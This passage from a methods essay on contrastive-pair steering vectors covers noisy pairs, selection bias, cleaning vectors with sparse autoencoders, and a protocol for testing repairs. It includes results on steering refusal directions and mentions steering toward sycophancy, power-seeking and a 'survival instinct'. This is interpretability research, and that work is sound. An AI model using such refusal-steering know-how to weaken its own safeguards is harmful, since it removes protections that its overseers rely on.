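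When Anderson and colleagues added power-seeking pairs to a wealth-seeking set, the Lee–Valiant estimator produced a direction closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because it had removed good examples and kept power-seeking ones. Results for other related behaviours were mixed. Sometimes the added pairs improved steering toward the target, perhaps because they broadened it.

Pairs that contrast a closely related trait barely change the angle between the resulting direction and the target, which is the angle researchers usually check. Suppose 30% of the pairs in a set about seeking wealth contrast seeking power instead, the two traits' directions have a cosine of 0.8, and all the vectors have the same length. Ignoring noise, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.98 with seeking wealth, but its cosine with seeking power rises from 0.80 to 0.90. No statistic based on distance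 is likely to settle whether that matters, so someone has to reread the pairs and decide whether seeking power belongs in the set.

Even unrelated bad points can go undetected when each point is checked separately. Anderson and Phillips describe a hard case in which the bad points form a tight cluster as far from the centre as ordinary points are. With 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about 64. If the cluster contained 10% of the points, it would shift the mean by about 6.4, while the sampling error of a mean of 800 points is about 2.3. No single point would look unusual, but a cluster analysis could reveal the group.

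### How screening narrows a trait

Psychologists have debated since the 1940s whether a more reliable test is always a better one, as *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts. In 1954 Jane Loevinger gave the name "attenuation paradox" to the fact that raising reliability can lower validity. Ledyard Tucker had already worked out the extreme case, in which a test's questions are equally difficult and correlate perfectly. Anyone who passes one question then passes them all, so a test of 50 questions gives only two possible scores.

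Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that the usual correlation coefficient is unsuitable for studying the paradox. With a coefficient that allows curved relationships, the paradox still occurred, but in fewer cases. Tucker's version doesn't apply to contrastive pairs, because identical difference vectors would be ideal if they all pointed in the target direction.

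Researchers who keep the items that agree best can end up with many versions of one part of the trait, and this risk carries over to prompt pairs. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) showed the problem in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, using 241 questions about health, already sorted into five subjects. In separate runs, an algorithm used answers from 520 people to choose 75 questions, 15 per subject. When it maximised consistency, 12 of the 15 questions about healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and none covered drug use or hygiene. When it favoured coverage, the questions covered all these topics, but the test became much less consistent.

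The compromise version met nearly all the targets for both, although it still leaned toward nutrition. The study had no outside health measure, so it could not test which version predicted best. It also treated low correlations as a sign of coverage, which would be risky with contrastive pairs because noise also lowers cosines. Counting the pairs in each cell of the table of specifications measures coverage more directly.

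The same narrowing can happen in a set of 48 honesty pairs. Suppose 36 are about admitting unwelcome facts and 12 are about volunteering facts the listener needs. Pairs of the same kind have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, and pairs of different kinds have a cosine of 0.1. Item-rest agreement is 0.51 for the larger group and 0.30 for the smaller one, so deleting the lowest quarter removes every pair about volunteering facts. Cronbach's alpha rises from 0.932 to 0.939, but the cosine between the honesty direction and the underlying direction for volunteering facts falls from 0.56 to 0.32.

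If the goal is prediction, the researcher may want less agreement. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* explains that measuring one trait favours items that correlate highly, whereas predicting an outcome favours items that each add something different. For difference vectors of length 1, if each has a cosine of $q$ with the target and any two have a cosine of $r$, the mean of $N$ vectors has a cosine with the target of

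$$\frac{Nq}{\sqrt{N + N(N-1)r}}$$

With 50 pairs and $q = 0.3$, this is 0.91 when $r = 0.09$ and 0.54 when $r = 0.3$. The individual pairs are equally good in both sets, but those in the second set also share something irrelevant, which doesn't average out. If two pairs match the criterion equally well, it is therefore better to keep the one that resembles the others less.

When a consistent set turns out narrower than planned, Steger and colleagues recommend either renaming what it measures or writing a broader pool of items and starting again. If the pairs about volunteering facts can't be fixed, the researcher should call the result a direction for admitting facts.

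### Scores that select something else

A selection rule can also change a direction by picking examples that differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. *Genesis Steering* has the most useful experiment on this, which built refusal directions from refusals and compliant responses, ranked by scores meant to show whether the model had trained on them. The examples weren't matched pairs and the scores weren't item statistics, but the experiment's controls apply to any selection rule.

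The researchers used each score to pick the top and bottom thirds of every dataset, and also drew 50 random thirds. They then compared the direction from each third with the direction from the full dataset. In Tülu, a model whose training data are public, the random thirds had median cosines of 0.966 to 0.999 with the full direction, while the thirds picked by a score ranged from 0.886 to 0.983. In a Llama model of the same size, the thirds picked by a score ranged from 0.851 to 0.968. Selecting pairs by score changed the direction more than the smaller number of examples could explain.

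A turn away from the full direction isn't necessarily bad, since removing the off-construct pairs from the 100-pair set turns its direction by 35 degrees. The steering results show whether the turn helped. The researchers built directions from 128 refusals and 128 compliant responses and measured steerability. This is the share of prompts on which some steering strength changes the response as intended, averaged over harmful and harmless requests:

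| Examples used | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.973 | 0.950 |
| Random draws, average | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Random draws, range | 0.949–0.981 | 0.929–0.965 |
| Top-ranked by a combination of scores | 0.979 | 0.837 |
| Top-ranked by the worst score for Llama | 0.974 | 0.489 |

In Tülu, the top-ranked examples did slightly better than the average random draw (0.979 versus 0.973), but their result was within the range of the draws. Comparing them only with the average might have suggested that the scores helped slightly. In Llama, the top-ranked examples did worse than every random draw.

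An imbalance between datasets may explain the worst result. Selecting responses by score gave 41 refusals but only five compliant responses from one dataset, and 29 refusals but 74 compliant responses from another, so the resulting direction contrasted the datasets as well as refusal and compliance. It had a cosine of only 0.65 with the full direction, and steering with it produced degenerate text on 41% of prompts. Keeping or removing both sides of a pair together prevents most of this imbalance, although a rule can still favour pairs from one source.

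Testing on the cases used for selection can also make dropping pairs look more useful than it is. Suppose every pair in a set separates honest from dishonest cases equally well, but the measured separation for each pair has an independent error of 0.14 standard deviations. Dropping the quarter with the lowest measured values raises the average of the rest by about 0.06. If the true separation is 0.3, the set appears to improve by 20%, but none of that gain will carry over to new cases.

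### Cleaning the direction instead of the pairs

Researchers can also leave the pairs unchanged and remove unwanted parts of the finished direction. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, because people can often describe its features in words.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built directions from 50 pairs for each of five behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They listed the features that were more active on the positive side and gave GPT-4o-mini a description of each one. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the feature was relevant to the behaviour. The researchers then searched for relevant features that the pairs had missed, and combined everything as

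$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

More than 93.6% of the features found in the original directions were irrelevant, and the directions captured only 42.2% of the relevant features. The first figure is a percentage of features, so it doesn't mean that 93.6% of a direction's length was noise.

The cleaned directions steered better on open-ended questions for all five behaviours. The success rate rose from 20% to 34% for sycophancy, from 78% to 88% for the survival instinct, and from 46% to 56% on average across the five. Each test had only 50 questions, so a ten-point gain is five questions. Wang and colleagues also tuned four settings separately for each behaviour. If they used the test questions for tuning, the new method may have partly fit the test. The method also adds features as well as removing them, so we can't tell from the overall gain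 how much harm the bad pairs had done.

The method could remove too much because it weights each irrelevant feature by its average activity on the positive side, not by the difference between the two sides. A feature that is very active on both sides mostly cancels out of the original direction but can still get a large weight in $v_{\text{noise}}$.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, choose features by how well they separate positive from negative examples instead of by meaning. They amplify those features, rebuild the activations and compute the direction from the result. Success rates rose by 4 to 16% across six concepts. The method should work well against noise that varies from pair to pair. But if every honest answer is longer than its partner, features related to length will also separate the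 two sides very well, and the method will amplify them.

Judging features by their descriptions can catch a shared fault like length, provided the descriptions are accurate. To check this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steer with each component on held-out instructions and see whether the effect matches its description. Cleaning a direction still doesn't repair the pairs. If the set has no examples of volunteering facts, a search for missing features might add some of that facet to the direction, but the researcher would still need new pairs to test it.

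### Choosing a repair for each fault

The following recommendations combine the measured results with the arithmetic above. No published study appears to have compared all these repairs on the same contrastive pairs.

| Finding | Repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are swapped | Swap them back | This recovers the length and keeps the pair |
| One pair has an irrelevant difference, such as length | Rewrite the side that causes it | The pair may still cover a useful situation |
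| Every pair has the same irrelevant difference | Rewrite the whole set | Deleting some pairs leaves the same fault in the others |
| A few pairs contrast another trait | Drop them and write replacements for the same cells | Dropping restores the angle, and replacements restore coverage |
| A pair agrees poorly but covers a planned facet | Keep it and write more like it | Its low score may only mean that the facet is rare in the set |
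| A pair looks right but points the opposite way | Check for a negation or an answer the model disfavours, then balance the set | The pair may be cancelling a bias in the others |
| A difference vector is unusually long | Shorten it to the median length | One pair shouldn't count as several |
| A difference vector is very short | Rewrite the pair to make the contrast clearer | Scaling it up would mostly amplify noise |
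| Several pairs are near-copies | Average them and count them as one | Copies add weight without adding evidence |
| A pair harms detection but helps steering | Drop it from the detector only | The two uses need different properties |
| A pair has negative influence but no visible fault | Keep it, or give it half weight | The influence of one pair is usually too noisy to justify deletion |

Half weight costs little if the suspicion is wrong. The effective number of pairs with weights $w_i$ is

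$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Giving 15 of 100 pairs half weight leaves an effective sample size of 96, compared with 85 if the researcher deletes them. But weighting pairs by their item-rest agreement has the same bias as deleting them by it, since both favour whatever most pairs share.

Rewriting a flagged pair takes longer than deleting it, but it preserves the size and coverage of the set. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also supports keeping the set large, since it concludes that researchers should collect more pairs instead of looking for the ones with the greatest possible contrast.

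### Testing whether the repair helped

A fair test has to separate the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the effects of having fewer pairs, a different vector length and several attempts. This procedure does so:

1. Before scoring any pairs, divide the outside cases into a development set and a test set. Keep cases that share a topic or template together, and put some cases in the test set whose format differs from that of the pairs.
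2. Use the development set to choose the repair rule, the layer and the steering strength. Write the rule down, including any cutoff, before looking at the test set.
3. Build one direction from the original pairs and one from the repaired pairs.
4. Make controls by deleting the same number of pairs at random from the original set. For a detector, 199 random deletions take little compute. For steering, 20 may be all that is practical.
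5. Run every direction on the test set once. Measure the target trait, at least one rival trait and the side effects on ordinary text.

Random deletion should happen in two ways. Deleting pairs from anywhere in the set shows whether the repair beats careless pruning. Deleting the same number from each cell of the table of specifications as the repair did shows whether it chose the right pairs within those cells. If $k$ of $R$ random deletions do at least as well as the repair, the chance of such a result when the rule is no better than random is about

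$$\frac{k+1}{R+1}$$

With 199 deletions and $k = 4$, this is 0.025. With 20 deletions, even a repair that beats them all gets only 0.048.

Other repairs need different controls. For down-weighting, the researcher can shuffle the same weights among the pairs. For rewriting, the best control is to rewrite an equal number of unflagged pairs with the same care. Otherwise an improvement might come from the extra editing alone.

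Each direction also needs its own steering strength, tuned on the development set. In a test with a vegan persona, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. A single fixed strength could therefore favour either the original or the repaired set. After tuning, the directions should be compared at equal levels of side effects.

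Detecting a small gain requires many test cases. Suppose the two directions give different results on 20 of 200 cases, and the repaired one is right on 14 of those 20. Its accuracy is four percentage points higher, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time if the directions were equally good.

The researcher should publish both the original and repaired sets of pairs, marking every pair they deleted, rewrote or reweighted and giving the reason. They should also report the cosine between the two directions and, for each set, the number of pairs per cell, split-half reliability, vector length, and the scores for detection, steering and the rival trait. If the repaired set doesn't beat the random deletions, it is safest to return to the original set and correct only the faults visible on rereading.
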